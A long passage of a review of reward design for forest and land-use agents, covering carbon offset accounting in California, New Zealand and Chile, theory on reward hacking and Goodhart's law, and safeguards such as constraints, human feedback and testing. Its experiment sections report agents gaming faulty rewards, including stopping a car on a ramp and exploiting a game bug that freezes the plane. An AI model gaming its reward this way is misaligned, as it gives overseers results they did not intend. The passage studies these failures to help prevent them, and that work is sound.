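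How much carbon the payments saved also depends on what the owners would have done without them, which is harder to establish. Best argues that profitable, legal logging has reduced the carbon on most commercial forest land, and that carbon-rich forests are rare as a result. If the owner of an ordinary wet forest in the Southern Cascades would have logged it down to 121.8 tonnes per acre, the credits represent carbon that the payment saved, even though P is a poor average. Badgley and colleagues accept that this may be true of some projects but find it implausible for nearly all of them. Their figure of 30 million measures the error in P and assumes that every owner would have logged without the payment. If some would not have, the number of credits that represent no saved carbon could be higher.

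Owners who sell credits also give up the option of logging heavily during the 100-year commitment. This has some value for the climate even where too many credits were issued.

This miscounted carbon term meant that an owner could profit by enrolling the right forest, without any change in its management. ProPublica's *The California Air Resources Board Challenges Our Carbon Credits Investigations* points out that the rules allowed this and that owners could benefit without knowing the averages were flawed.

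### Insurance against fire

California also has to account for forests that burn after their owners have sold the credits. Each project puts part of its credits into a shared *buffer pool*, and when fire destroys credited carbon, CARB cancels the same number of credits from the pool. CARB puts the typical contribution at 17 to 19 percent, of which only 2 to 4 percentage points are for fire, depending on whether the owner actively manages fire risk. An owner in a dry, fire-prone area can therefore contribute the same share as one in a wet forest that seldom burns.

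*California's forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized* tests whether the pool is large enough to last 100 years. The analysis overlays maps of fires and projects, uses Forest Service data on burn severity to estimate how many trees died, and subtracts the carbon that salvaged timber would keep in wood products. In less than ten years, fires in six projects had used up nearly a fifth of the pool, which is at least 95 percent of what all projects had contributed to cover 100 years of fire. A single disease, sudden oak death, could use up everything set aside for disease and insects.

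Fire losses can exceed the share of the pool set aside for fire without emptying the pool, because any credit in it can cover any kind of loss. New projects also add credits, though each adds another forest that could burn. In 2021, when it had cancelled only 1.1 million credits, CARB argued that having projects in 29 states spread the risk. The Climate Trust's *CARB forest offset crediting is conservative* (2022) reported, as a takeaway from a CARB workshop, that projects were probably contributing too many credits to cover fire.

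Later losses make that hard to defend. CarbonPlan (2022), a research group whose staff worked on both critical studies, reported that two burned projects had declared substantially higher losses than expected, which would bring the confirmed total above 5 million credits. The 2021 Bootleg Fire burned nearly 100,000 acres of the Klamath East project in Oregon, and CARB ended the project and cancelled 1.14 million credits (Badgley, 2024, *Think twice before resurrecting burned offset projects*). CarbonPlan (2023) calculated that fire had consumed nearly a third of the pool by late 2023, and put the amount set aside for fire at 6.6 million credits. In 2024, fires burned a record number of enrolled forests (Badgley, 2024, *Increasingly active wildfire seasons threaten the sustainability of forest-backed carbon offset programs*).

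The official balance omits some losses because owners have up to 23 months to report them. CARB reported 28.3 million credits in September 2025, but CarbonPlan (2025) calculated that counting losses from the 2020 Lionshead Fire would make the pool about 10 percent smaller. In July 2026, another fire burned more than half of the Opal Mountain project in Oregon. CarbonPlan (2026) expects the pool to lose more than 500,000 credits as a result, about 2 percent of what remains. The pool would still hold around 25 million credits after both losses, but it has to cover most of the century, and the warming climate is likely to bring more fire.

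The carbon term was miscounted here too, because contributions to the shared pool were based on too low an estimate of the chance of losing the carbon. The pool also weakens the incentive to avoid risky sites, because other projects' credits help cover the losses.

CARB proposed new rules in 2026. The California Forest Carbon Coalition accepts that the changes are meant to strengthen the programme's integrity but complains that they add friction for project operators. A 2025 state law also counts offsets within the total emissions budget, which should limit how far a bad credit can raise emissions.

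### Pine on New Zealand farmland

Under New Zealand's emissions trading scheme, owners who plant forest on land that was not forest at the end of 1989 can earn one unit for each tonne of carbon dioxide the trees take up, and sell the units to companies that must cover their own emissions. In the first decades after planting, radiata pine, an introduced species, takes up carbon much faster than native forest. Owners who want carbon income soon therefore usually plant pine, and sheep and cattle farms are often the cheapest land to plant.

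New Zealand's Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, an independent watchdog, has argued that forests should not be used to offset fossil emissions, because a forest may lose its carbon long before the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels leaves the air. The forestry industry answers that the country needs new forests to meet its climate targets and that changes to the rules deter investors. In 2025, the government restricted the entry of new pine forests on more productive farmland into the emissions trading scheme.

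That restriction addresses one outcome the payment omits, the loss of farms, by limiting where owners can plant. The payment also omits native species, and owners still earn the same per tonne stored in pine as in native trees. The Commissioner objects that the scheme miscounts carbon by treating carbon in trees as equal to carbon left underground.

### How far landowners resemble trained agents

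Landowners care about more than the payment. Some like native trees, distrust the government or want to leave a farm to their children, and the law limits what they can do. The Chilean model puts such motives into ε. If a plantation and native forest have the same V for an owner, the model gives each a 50 percent chance. A subsidy that raises V for the plantation by 0.1 increases its chance to only 52.5 percent. A trained policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value would choose the plantation every time, however small the subsidy. The Chilean results may therefore understate how strongly an agent would respond to the same incomplete payment, provided its training worked. Training does not always work, as several of the BoreaRL agents show.

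Californian owners and developers could know that a forest held more carbon than its regional average because they had measured it. An agent, by contrast, would find the flaw in P only if its training data included both the real carbon and the faulty average. With both, it could check every eligible forest in the country, while a developer checks only a few.

A forester can reject an agent's plan to clear old native trees, and a government can refuse to fund it. But people may adopt an agent's policy because they lack the time or knowledge to check each recommendation. Chile's landowners made different choices from one another under the same subsidy, but if many owners followed the same policy, its mistakes would recur on every similar property.

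## When maximising an incomplete reward causes harm

Neither the carbon price in the Finnish spruce models nor Chile's planting subsidy rewarded habitat, but deadwood increased under the carbon price and native forest shrank under the subsidy. Theoretical work on incomplete rewards helps explain the difference. The effect on an omitted outcome depends on whether it competes with the rewarded outcome for something, such as land, and on how far the agent maximises the reward.

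### The theorem on omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by L *attributes*, quantities that people want more of. For a forest, these might be carbon, habitat and streamflow. The state s lists the level of each attribute, and the overall value to people, U(s), rises with every one of them. Attribute i has a floor b_i, the lowest level it can reach. The attributes also share limited resources, so a state is possible only if

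C(s) ≤ 0

where C rises with every attribute. Once the resources are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another.

The agent's reward rises with J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and ignores the rest. The agent keeps changing the world until its reward is as high as possible. If the state settles at some s*, then

s*_k = b_k for every attribute k that the reward leaves out.

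When the agent maximises the reward, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If some habitat remained above the floor, the agent could still increase the reward by removing a little of it and using the freed land to store carbon.

Ending at the floor may be tolerable if the floor is high. A second theorem covers the case where it is not. It says that continued optimisation takes U below any level u, however low, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This requires that pushing any attribute far enough, up or down, makes the state either impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns are the typical cause. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

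(∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

which is the value of a little more of it per unit of resource used. If sensitivity falls towards zero as each attribute grows, and a few technical conditions hold, the theorem applies. In their own example, a system recommends online content and people care about four attributes, including advertising revenue and community well-being. Whichever two attributes the reward included, total value eventually fell below its starting level.

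Unlimited loss is an idealisation for land, since habitat cannot fall below zero hectares. The result about floors applies more directly, and losing all the habitat would still be a serious harm.

### Splitting one unit of land

Suppose a manager divides one unit of land between a carbon plantation, x, and native habitat, 1 − x. The true value is

U = √x + √(1 − x)

and the reward is √x. The square roots give diminishing returns, so the first tenth of plantation adds more than the last.

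At x = 0.1, the sensitivity is 1.58 for plantation and 0.53 for habitat, so converting some habitat is worthwhile. The sensitivities are equal at x = 0.5, and beyond that each further conversion loses more than it gains. The reward still keeps rising, so the agent continues to x = 1.

Now suppose that the carbon forest is also habitat, with quality q relative to native habitat. The total habitat is then 1 − x + qx. In a third case, the land starts as bare fields and its habitat improves in step with carbon, so the true value is 2√x.

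| Share of carbon forest, x | Reward | True value if carbon forest is no use as habitat (q = 0) | True value if it is half as good (q = 0.5) | True value if habitat rises with carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.26 | 1.29 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.57 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.26 | 1.69 | 1.90 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.71 | 2.00 |

The agent behaves the same way and earns the same reward in all three cases, so telling which case applies requires knowledge of the forest. The overall loss disappears once q reaches about 0.38, where √q = 1 − q and the last conversion breaks even.

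Total value can rise even when one part of it falls. When q is 0.5, habitat falls from 0.95 to 0.5, and the total rises only because the formula lets carbon offset the lost habitat. Someone who thinks no amount of carbon compensates for a lost species would reject that formula.

The theorem fails in the third case because reducing habitat no longer frees resources for carbon. The Finnish spruce stands were similar, because the old trees that held the carbon also became the deadwood. Chile is closer to the first case, because plantation and native forest competed for the same hectare, and forest and cropland competed in the same way in the global land-use search by Young and colleagues. CAPTAIN, the restoration planner, falls in between, because its carbon-only agent passed over sites that were good for species but could not destroy habitat.

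The theorem also assumes that the reward stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that value can keep improving if people repeatedly switch the reward to the attributes with the highest sensitivity. This works if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. In the land example, people would reward plantation up to x = 0.5 and then stop, but they would need to know how much the remaining habitat was worth.

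### When one reward can safely replace another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a substitute reward can make the true result worse. Let J₁(π) be the expected total of the true reward under policy π, and J₂(π) the expected total of the substitute. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

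The substitute then ranks π above π′, although π′ has the higher true total. If no such pair exists, increasing the substitute never reduces the true total.

A reward can leave something out and still be safe by this standard. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans some of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is safe, because the omitted kitchen is worth no more than either of them. If the reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which together are worth twice as much.

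Safe omissions become much rarer when policies can include chance. Consider three plans for an old forest:

| Plan | Carbon reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A: fell nothing | 1 | 2 |
| B: fell half, but keep the trees that matter most to wildlife | 0 | 1 |
| C: fell half, including those trees | 0 | 0 |

Plans B and C get the same carbon reward, but no worse plan gets a higher reward than a better one. However, a policy that picks A with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.9 has an expected carbon reward of 0.1, which is higher than plan B's, but a true value of only 0.2.

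Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Across all policies that choose actions using only the current state, including those that randomise, one reward can safely replace another only if both rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. The result still holds when considering only policies that score close to the best on the substitute. But for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, there is a safe substitute that ranks them differently.

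By this definition, almost any carbon reward is hackable if people also value wildlife. Harm is therefore possible, but not necessarily likely. In the forest with three age classes, the carbon and wildlife rewards led to the same best policy, although some worse policies ranked differently under the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, partly because it counts policies that an agent would be unlikely to find.

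*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test. It starts from a *base policy*, such as present management, under which the substitute and true rewards are correlated. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the substitute has a lower true total than the base policy. In the land example with q = 0, the agent's true total falls from 1.26 to 1.00, so it is hacking the reward. With q = 0.5 the total ends at 1.71, which does not count as hacking.

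Judged on deadwood alone, whether maximising the carbon reward causes harm depends on the base policy used for comparison. With a carbon price of 200 euros and 1 percent interest, Gnista's spruce stand held far more deadwood than under ordinary timber management, but less than an unharvested stand.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same kind of test. It proves that the best policy under its corrected reward scores at least as high on the true reward as a chosen reference policy. This guarantee is weak if the reference policy manages the land poorly.

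### Why the true result can rise and then fall

A reward that gives good results at first may still be unsafe to keep maximising. This is a form of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain it geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. For each state and action, they count how often a policy takes that action in that state, discounting later years. These counts form a vector η, and the expected total reward is the weighted sum η·R.

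The possible vectors fill a solid shape with flat faces. Training moves through this shape roughly in the direction that raises the incomplete reward fastest. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, the true total also rises at first. When training reaches a face, which is a limit on what is possible, it must turn and move along the face. Moving in this new direction may lower the true total.

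A small budget problem has the same geometry. Suppose a manager can spend up to 1 in total on planting (a) and habitat restoration (b). The true value is a + 1.5b, but the reward is 2a + b. Starting from zero, the fastest way to raise the reward is to increase planting and restoration in a ratio of 2 to 1.

| Stage | Planting | Restoration | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
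| Budget runs out | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| Reward reaches its maximum | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Once the agent has spent the whole budget, it can raise the reward only by moving funds from restoration to planting. This example has no diminishing returns, so the fall has a different cause than in the land example. The reward also includes both outcomes, which shows that weighting an outcome wrongly can produce the same pattern as omitting it.

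To see how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated pairs of random rewards in small simulated problems, such as grids and branching trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. This share is weak evidence about forestry, where designers don't choose rewards at random. Falls were milder when agents planned over shorter periods, but an agent managing a forest has to plan decades ahead.

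Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop training. Let θ be the largest plausible angle between the true reward and the reward the agent receives, and |R| the length of the reward vector. Training should stop when the gain in reward per unit of change in η drops below sin(θ)·|R|. In the budget problem, the angle is about 30 degrees and the threshold is about 1.1. The reward grows by 2.24 per unit of change in η until the money runs out, and by only 0.71 afterwards, so the rule stops training just before the true value starts to fall.

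The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but on average it gave up 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the type of problem. It also fails if θ is set too low. A forester could estimate θ by asking experts to judge a sample of plans, but if the experts also overlooked an outcome, the estimate would not account for it.

### Experiments with more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents do more damage with a faulty reward. They built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each reward and measured how well the networks achieved the intended goal.

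In five of the nine cases, the true result got worse as the networks grew. In four of those, it dropped suddenly when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. For example, one traffic reward measured average speed, although the aim was short journeys. Small networks helped a self-driving car merge onto a highway. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which left its passengers stuck but kept the average speed high because the many cars on the highway could keep moving fast.

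Pan and colleagues found that the faulty and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases where the true result got worse. The correlation was weaker in trained agents than early in training, but still high. A carbon reward that tracks habitat well across existing forests could therefore mislead an agent that creates forests unlike them.

Larger networks led to worse results for only one of the four rewards with wrong weights, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing, measured it in too few places or left something out. Longer training eventually lowered the true score for another wrongly weighted reward, in Riverraid. More precise control also made results worse in one traffic test.

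Pan and colleagues chose the nine rewards themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. Their networks were also small by today's standards. The experiments are most useful as a warning that a forest reward found harmless with one agent needs a new test when someone trains a stronger agent or gives the agent finer control over planting and felling. In the land example, a weak agent that stopped at x = 0.5 would look excellent, but a better agent with the same reward would go on to destroy the habitat.

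### Four faults, and failure to learn

Write the true value of a policy as a sum over outcomes, Σ vᵢ·yᵢ, where yᵢ is what happens to outcome i in the real forest and vᵢ is how much people care about it. The agent instead maximises Σ wᵢ·mᵢ, where mᵢ is a measurement taken in the simulator and wᵢ is its weight. Four faults can separate the two sums:

- an omitted outcome, where people value the outcome but its weight wᵢ is zero
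- a wrong weight, where the reward includes the outcome but counts it for too much or too little
- a wrong measurement, where mᵢ would differ from yᵢ even in a perfect simulator
- a simulator error, where the measurement is sound but the simulated forest responds differently from a real one.

Leaving an outcome out of the reward is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, but correcting the omission usually takes more work than changing a weight, because someone first has to find a way to measure the outcome. All four faults appear in the forest and land-use studies, though they don't always cause harm.

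| Study | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gnista and Assmuth, carbon price | Omitted outcome: habitat in dead trees | Deadwood increased in Gnista's stand; Assmuth's kept more broadleaved trees |
| Silvestro and colleagues, restoration for carbon only | Omitted outcome: species | Species gained less than they could have |
| Young and colleagues, two objectives | Omitted outcome: food production | Much cropland became forest |
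| Yao, land values only | Wrong weight: built land above trees | Built land spread |
| Gnista, payment for deadwood at 3 percent interest | Wrong measurement: discounted total instead of lasting supply | Deadwood rose early, then fell back |
| Silvestro and colleagues, reward for protected area | Wrong measurement: area in place of species | The agent bought cheap land and protected species poorly |
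| Tahvonen and colleagues, test of size-class models | Simulator error: distorted tree growth | Harvest times shifted and profits looked too high |

Some of these labels depend on what the designers wanted. The area reward omitted species if they valued protected area for its own sake, but it was a wrong measurement if area was only a stand-in for species. Yao's land values also left out the lake's fish, so one reward can have several faults.

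Harm from simulator error has the least direct evidence in forestry. No forest study has shown an agent exploiting such an error as clearly as Pan and colleagues did in the video game Riverraid. They rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. The game clock kept running, so these agents collected the reward while the plane stayed still.

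An agent can also neglect an outcome that its reward counts correctly. If another policy does better on that outcome and also scores higher on the agent's own reward, the agent failed to learn. This happened to Yao's agent at the shoreline, where the greedy search did better and earned a higher reward. In BoreaRL, the PPO Gated agent neglected a thaw reward that it had received throughout training. Its average combined score was 4.7, only slightly above the 4.3 that Dsouza and colleagues report for a fixed rule that aims for 1,000 stems per hectare.

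Poor learning can hide a fault in the reward. For example, BoreaRL's soil cap could reward carbon loss, but nobody has reported an agent exploiting it. If researchers train a better agent that no longer neglects permafrost, it may also be the first to exploit the cap.

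## Reward design, testing and oversight

Designers could fix BoreaRL's soil cap by changing one term, because the fault is visible in the formula. But if nobody thought to include an outcome, nothing in the formula shows that it is missing. Some safeguards change what the agent learns to do, while others test the finished policy or limit how far people rely on it.

### Several objectives

Adding an objective protects an outcome only if the objective measures that outcome. In BoreaRL, for example, the agent receives no reward for deadwood, whatever preference weight a manager chooses.

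Weighted sums can also miss good compromises between the outcomes they do include. Suppose an agent can choose among three plans:

| Plan | Timber | Habitat |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

If timber has weight w and habitat has weight 1 − w, plan A scores 10w, plan C scores 10(1 − w), and plan B scores 4 whatever the weight. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so A or C always scores at least 5. No weight selects B, although it is the only plan that provides some of both. Dsouza and colleagues describe the trade-off between carbon and thaw as non-convex, so BoreaRL could also contain compromises that no weight selects.

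In Gnista's spruce stand, no deadwood price appears to select a plan with an intermediate amount of deadwood, although such plans exist. The reward was timber value plus a price times the discounted amount of deadwood. At 3 percent interest, that amount was 7.2 cubic metres per hectare at a price of 380 euros and 13.0 at 400 euros, and management switched suddenly between those prices. Carbon prices of 60 to 100 euros, however, led the agent to plans with 8.9 to 12.0 cubic metres per hectare.

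An owner of many stands can fill the gap on average by mixing the two plans on either side of it. These plans give long-run deadwood of 10 and 138 cubic metres per hectare, so using the second on about 8 percent of the land and the first on the rest would bring the average to 20, although most stands would still have only 10.

### Limits on ecological damage

Instead of putting a price on damage, designers can limit it. *Constrained reinforcement learning* solves the problem

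maximise E[ Σ γ^t · r_t ] subject to E[ Σ γ^t · c_t ] ≤ d

where r_t is the reward in year t, c_t is an ecological cost such as heat entering the permafrost, and d is the largest total cost allowed. E stands for the average over possible futures. A common method trains the agent on r_t − λ·c_t. It raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers λ when the cost is below it, so training finds the price of damage by itself.

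A limit on the average can permit results that a manager would reject. Suppose habitat must average at least 4 in the example above. An agent that picks plan A with probability 0.6 and plan C with probability 0.4 meets the limit and produces an average of 6 units of timber, more than plan B. But it leaves no habitat 60 percent of the time. Discounting weakens the limit further, since damage in 80 years hardly counts towards the total. A manager who wants plan B needs a limit that applies to every forest in every year.

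Rämö, Assmuth and Tahvonen (2019), in *Optimal Continuous Cover Forest Management with a Lower Bound Constraint*, set a limit of this stricter kind. Their model stand contains spruce, birch and other broadleaved trees, and must always hold a minimum volume of deadwood. They used conventional optimisation rather than a learning agent. With a single rate of decay, the rule would be

D_(t+1) = D_t · (1 − δ)^5 + M_t + F_t, with D_t ≥ D_min at every step

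D_t is the volume of deadwood, δ is the share that decays each year, and each step lasts five years. M_t is the volume of trees that die naturally, and F_t is the volume the owner fells and leaves on the ground. At 5 percent decay a year, a stand with 20 cubic metres of deadwood loses about 4.5 in five years. If natural deaths replace 2 of those, the owner has to fell and leave another 2.5 to keep the volume at 20.

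According to Gnista, a minimum of 20 cubic metres per hectare reduced long-run net timber income by 17 percent, and a minimum of 40 reduced it by 30 percent. Rämö and colleagues found that the owner felled almost the same total volume but left more of it in the forest. The stand also became more varied because the best plan grew more of the other broadleaves, even though the model neither rewarded nor restricted variety.

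The income figures describe the stand once it has settled into a steady pattern, and the owner's loss before then may be very different. Using a separate spruce model, Rämö (2017), in *On the economics of continuous cover forestry*, found that the first three harvests produced 80 to 94 percent of all discounted income. In Gnista's stand at 3 percent interest, reaching 20 to 40 cubic metres of deadwood raised long-run timber income but greatly reduced the discounted value.

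The limit also counts only total volume. A stand full of freshly felled small trunks would meet it but would not suit species that need large or well-rotted ones. *Correlated Proxies* objects more generally that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the right limits. Yao's evapotranspiration limit, which was too loose to have any effect, is an example. It also appears to be the only limit on an ecological outcome used to train any published forest or land-use agent.

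### Staying close to a known plan

Another safeguard penalises the agent for departing from a base policy, such as current management, because under that policy the reward is more likely to reflect what people want.

*Correlated Proxies* measures this departure with μ(s,a), the discounted share of time that the new policy spends in state s taking action a, and μ₀(s,a), the same share for the base policy. The distance between them is

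χ² = Σ μ(s,a)² / μ₀(s,a) − 1

which is zero when the policies behave identically. If r is the correlation between the reward and the true value under the base policy, then

gain in true value ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

with each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The agent maximises the reward minus a penalty that grows with χ².

Suppose present managers clear-cut one type of stand 10 percent of the time and thin it otherwise, while the new policy clear-cuts half the time and thins the other half. Then χ² is 0.25/0.1 + 0.25/0.9 − 1 = 1.78. If the reward rises by one standard deviation and the correlation r is 0.8, the true value must rise by at least 0.25 standard deviations. If r is 0.6, the formula allows a small loss. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the policy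 closer to the base when the correlation is weak.

In forestry, a penalty that compares only yearly actions, and not the states they lead to, could miss changes that build up over time. Planting slightly more trees than usual is a small change in any one year, but after 20 years it can produce a forest denser than any under present management.

*Correlated Proxies* tested the method on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a language model trained on human ratings. In all four, the penalty kept the true result from falling below the base policy's and let it improve. Nobody appears to have tried the method on a forest agent.

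The main objection is that present management may be harmful. A penalty for departing from ordinary Finnish timber management would discourage the agent from leaving more deadwood. If present managers never let a stand reach 250 years, χ² is infinite for any policy that does. The manager could choose a better base policy, such as the plan for a well-studied reserve, but would first have to know which policy is better.

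Estimating r also requires people to judge the true value of many real stands, and they may overlook the same outcomes that the reward omits. Risk-sensitive training, as in CAPTAIN, can miss these outcomes too.

### Asking the people affected

People who live in or near a forest may notice things that the designers left out of the reward. *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a 2026 preprint by Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, proposes a way to add local people's judgements to CAPTAIN's reward. Nobody has yet given the agent this feedback, so the method has not changed any conservation plan.

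CAPTAIN would first draw up a plan from data on species, threats and costs. Local people would respond by comparing alternative plans, marking places such as hunting grounds or sacred sites on a map, or commenting in words. The program would convert their responses into a second reward, weighted by α, and add it to the usual reward. After more training, the agent would produce a new plan for people to judge.

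For comparisons between plans, Silvestro and colleagues suggest the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn choices into scores:

P(people prefer plan 1 to plan 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(u₂ − u₁))

Here u₁ and u₂ are the scores of the two plans. If people prefer plan 1 in 73 percent of comparisons, its score is about one point higher.

Local people often disagree, and those with the most time, confidence or computer skills may give most of the feedback. Giving more weight to marginalised groups would help, but an average can still hide a plan that one group finds unacceptable. Silvestro and colleagues therefore prefer a *max-min* rule, which chooses the policy π that does best for the group it serves worst:

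π* = argmax over π of [ min over groups i of R_i(π) ]

Suppose the timber and habitat columns in the earlier table instead showed the satisfaction of two groups. Plan B would be best under this rule, because the worse-off group gets 4 under plan B and 0 under the other plans.

The rule also has weaknesses. A group that rates every plan badly can determine the choice, and the scores mean little unless the groups use comparable scales. Planners also list the groups beforehand, so a group missing from the list, like an omitted outcome, is not counted. Silvestro and colleagues accept that there may be no single plan that satisfies everyone, and suggest offering several for public discussion.

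They also propose using language models to play local officials and residents before any real consultation. This could show how much feedback it takes to change a plan, or what happens when the feedback is contradictory. They insist that these simulations must not replace real people, partly because the models were trained on data that contain little Indigenous knowledge.

Even people giving real feedback will not notice everything the reward omits. A resident comparing maps of two plans can see that one closes a hunting ground, but not what the soil temperature will be in 40 years.

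### A test protocol

However designers choose the reward, they should test the finished policy on results that played no part in training. A reasonable protocol has five parts:

1. Score the policy on ecological measures withheld from the reward.
2. Run it again in a second simulator.
3. Compare it with simple rules and a greedy search.
4. Change the weights and accounting assumptions.
5. Inspect its most extreme actions.

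The withheld measures should include the outcomes most likely to compete with the reward, such as deadwood, streamflow or heat entering frozen ground. Reporting them in physical units prevents a gain in one from hiding a loss in another. Designers should test at several points during training, because the true result can rise at first and fall later. If they keep adjusting the reward after seeing a withheld measure, they are in effect training on it, so they should save at least one measure until the end.

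A second simulator tests whether the policy's advantage comes from errors in the first. For example, a policy might score 10 against a simple rule's 8 in the first simulator, but 7 against the rule's 7.5 in the second. The two simulators should differ in the processes that matter most. For BoreaRL, that means adding a simulator with moss, peat and old frozen carbon.

Rämö found lower timber yields with an individual-tree model than with a size-class model, but solved the problem separately in each and did not test one finished policy in both. None of the studies in the table below reports running its policy in a second, independently built simulator. Young and colleagues compared their surrogate with BLUE, but that comparison does not measure the errors in BLUE itself.

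Comparisons between the learned policy and simple rules should use the same sites and weather. A greedy or longer search can help distinguish poor learning from a faulty reward. If the search earns more reward than the learned policy but does worse on the withheld measures, better training would probably increase the damage, so the designers need to fix the reward first.

Designers should vary the accounting assumptions, including the decay of wood products, the carbon left over from the previous forest, the discount rate and albedo. They can first rescore the existing policy under each assumption to see whether it still performs well. They should then retrain the agent, because a different assumption may lead it to a different plan. They should tell the manager if, for example, clear-cutting scores better than thinning only when wood products are assumed never to decay.

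| Study | Ecological result checked outside the reward | Compared with | What the study varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and colleagues, BoreaRL | Thaw score when only carbon counts | Four fixed rules | Carbon weight |
| Gnista, spruce stand | Deadwood under a carbon price | An unharvested stand | Prices and interest rate |
| Yao, Lake Malawi | None measured | Greedy search and random actions | Crop value and spatial terms |
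| Young and colleagues, global land use | None measured | Two conversion rules | Set of objectives |
| CAPTAIN, choosing protected areas | Species lost under a reward for area | Random selection and Marxan | Rewards and quality of surveys |
| CAPTAIN, restoration | Extinction risk under a carbon-only reward | Policies with other weights | Weights, and errors in carbon and cost data |

Extreme actions have received less attention. Designers should check the largest changes in land use, the sites with the worst held-out results, any action the agent repeats every year, and any action outside the surrogate's training examples. In the study by Young and colleagues, the obvious actions to check are the few very large conversions behind the evolved policy's advantage. A local forester or ecologist can often recognise a bad recommendation that an average would hide.

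These tests still depend on someone thinking of the right outcomes and on a model that can predict them. To test for deadwood, BoreaRL's users would need another model or field measurements.

### Learning from real forests

*Adaptive management* continues to test a plan after managers start using it. They act, monitor the results, update their understanding of the ecosystem and revise the plan. In the formal version, they begin with several competing models and a probability for each. Suppose two models of how thinning affects soil temperature are equally likely. If a new measurement is three times as likely under the first model as under the second, the first model's probability rises to 75 percent and the second's falls to 25 percent.

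*Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reviews three American cases of adaptive management. The US Fish and Wildlife Service has used it to regulate duck hunting since 1995, with regular monitoring of the birds. Its population model leaves out climate change, which is beginning to make the method less useful. On the Tallapoosa River, which has a hydropower dam, researchers reduced a complicated ecosystem to three states and four possible flow plans. After nearly a decade, people still disagreed about which plan was best. In Delaware Bay, proposals for managing the horseshoe crab harvest and protecting red knots, a migratory shorebird, included only two competing models.

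Chapman and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could handle more states and actions than these methods did. An agent can train in many simulators or learn from historical records. With historical records, however, it is hard to judge a policy that nobody has tried. Records from Finnish timber stands, for example, would contain little evidence about a 280-year rotation.

Forests also respond slowly. Duck managers can learn something every year, but the effect of thinning on deep soil may take decades to appear. Managers could learn faster by treating similar stands differently at the same time and leaving some untreated for comparison. They would still need to keep measuring the stands, and Chapman and colleagues list staff turnover and shifting goals among the risks to long programmes.

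Monitoring has to measure outcomes directly. In *Reflections from the Workshop on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation*, Xu, Rolf and colleagues (2023) point out that land classified as protected may still lack money or effective management. Conservation groups use AI most often for monitoring, such as identifying animals in photographs or mapping land cover from satellites. This could make it cheaper to track outcomes that a reward leaves out.

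### Actions that managers cannot undo

Adaptive management works poorly when a mistake is permanent. A manager can stop thinning if the soil begins to warm, but cannot quickly replace a 200-year-old tree or refreeze old permafrost.

Waiting for information can then be worth more than either acting or refusing to act. Suppose felling an old stand earns 10. There is a 30 percent chance that a rare species lives there, which would make the standing forest worth 30, and otherwise keeping the forest is worth nothing. Felling now earns 10, while never felling is worth 9 on average. If a one-year survey would find the species, surveying first is worth

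0.97 × (0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10) = 15.5

minus the cost of the survey. An agent can discover this choice only if it can order a survey and its simulator includes uncertainty about which species are present. Otherwise it will fell the stand. Managers can make up for this by requiring a field survey and human approval before anyone carries out an irreversible recommendation, and by trying new plans on small areas first.

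### Who chooses the objective and answers for errors

Whoever sets the reward decides whose interests count. Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022) argue in *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* that the choice of states and actions is just as important. In their fishery example, an agent that can only set a yearly quota will never recommend closing one area for a season, and an agent that observes only one fish stock cannot respond to changes in the rest of the ecosystem.

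In a commentary summarised in the Salata Institute's *To restore a forest, know when to step back* (2026), Pedro Brancalion and Marcelo Medeiros warn that AI models may reinforce the assumption that planting is better than natural regrowth. Models may also favour the few species with plenty of data, which would make restored forests more alike. Brancalion and Medeiros want people to set the goals and decide when to intervene, with AI helping to interpret the data.

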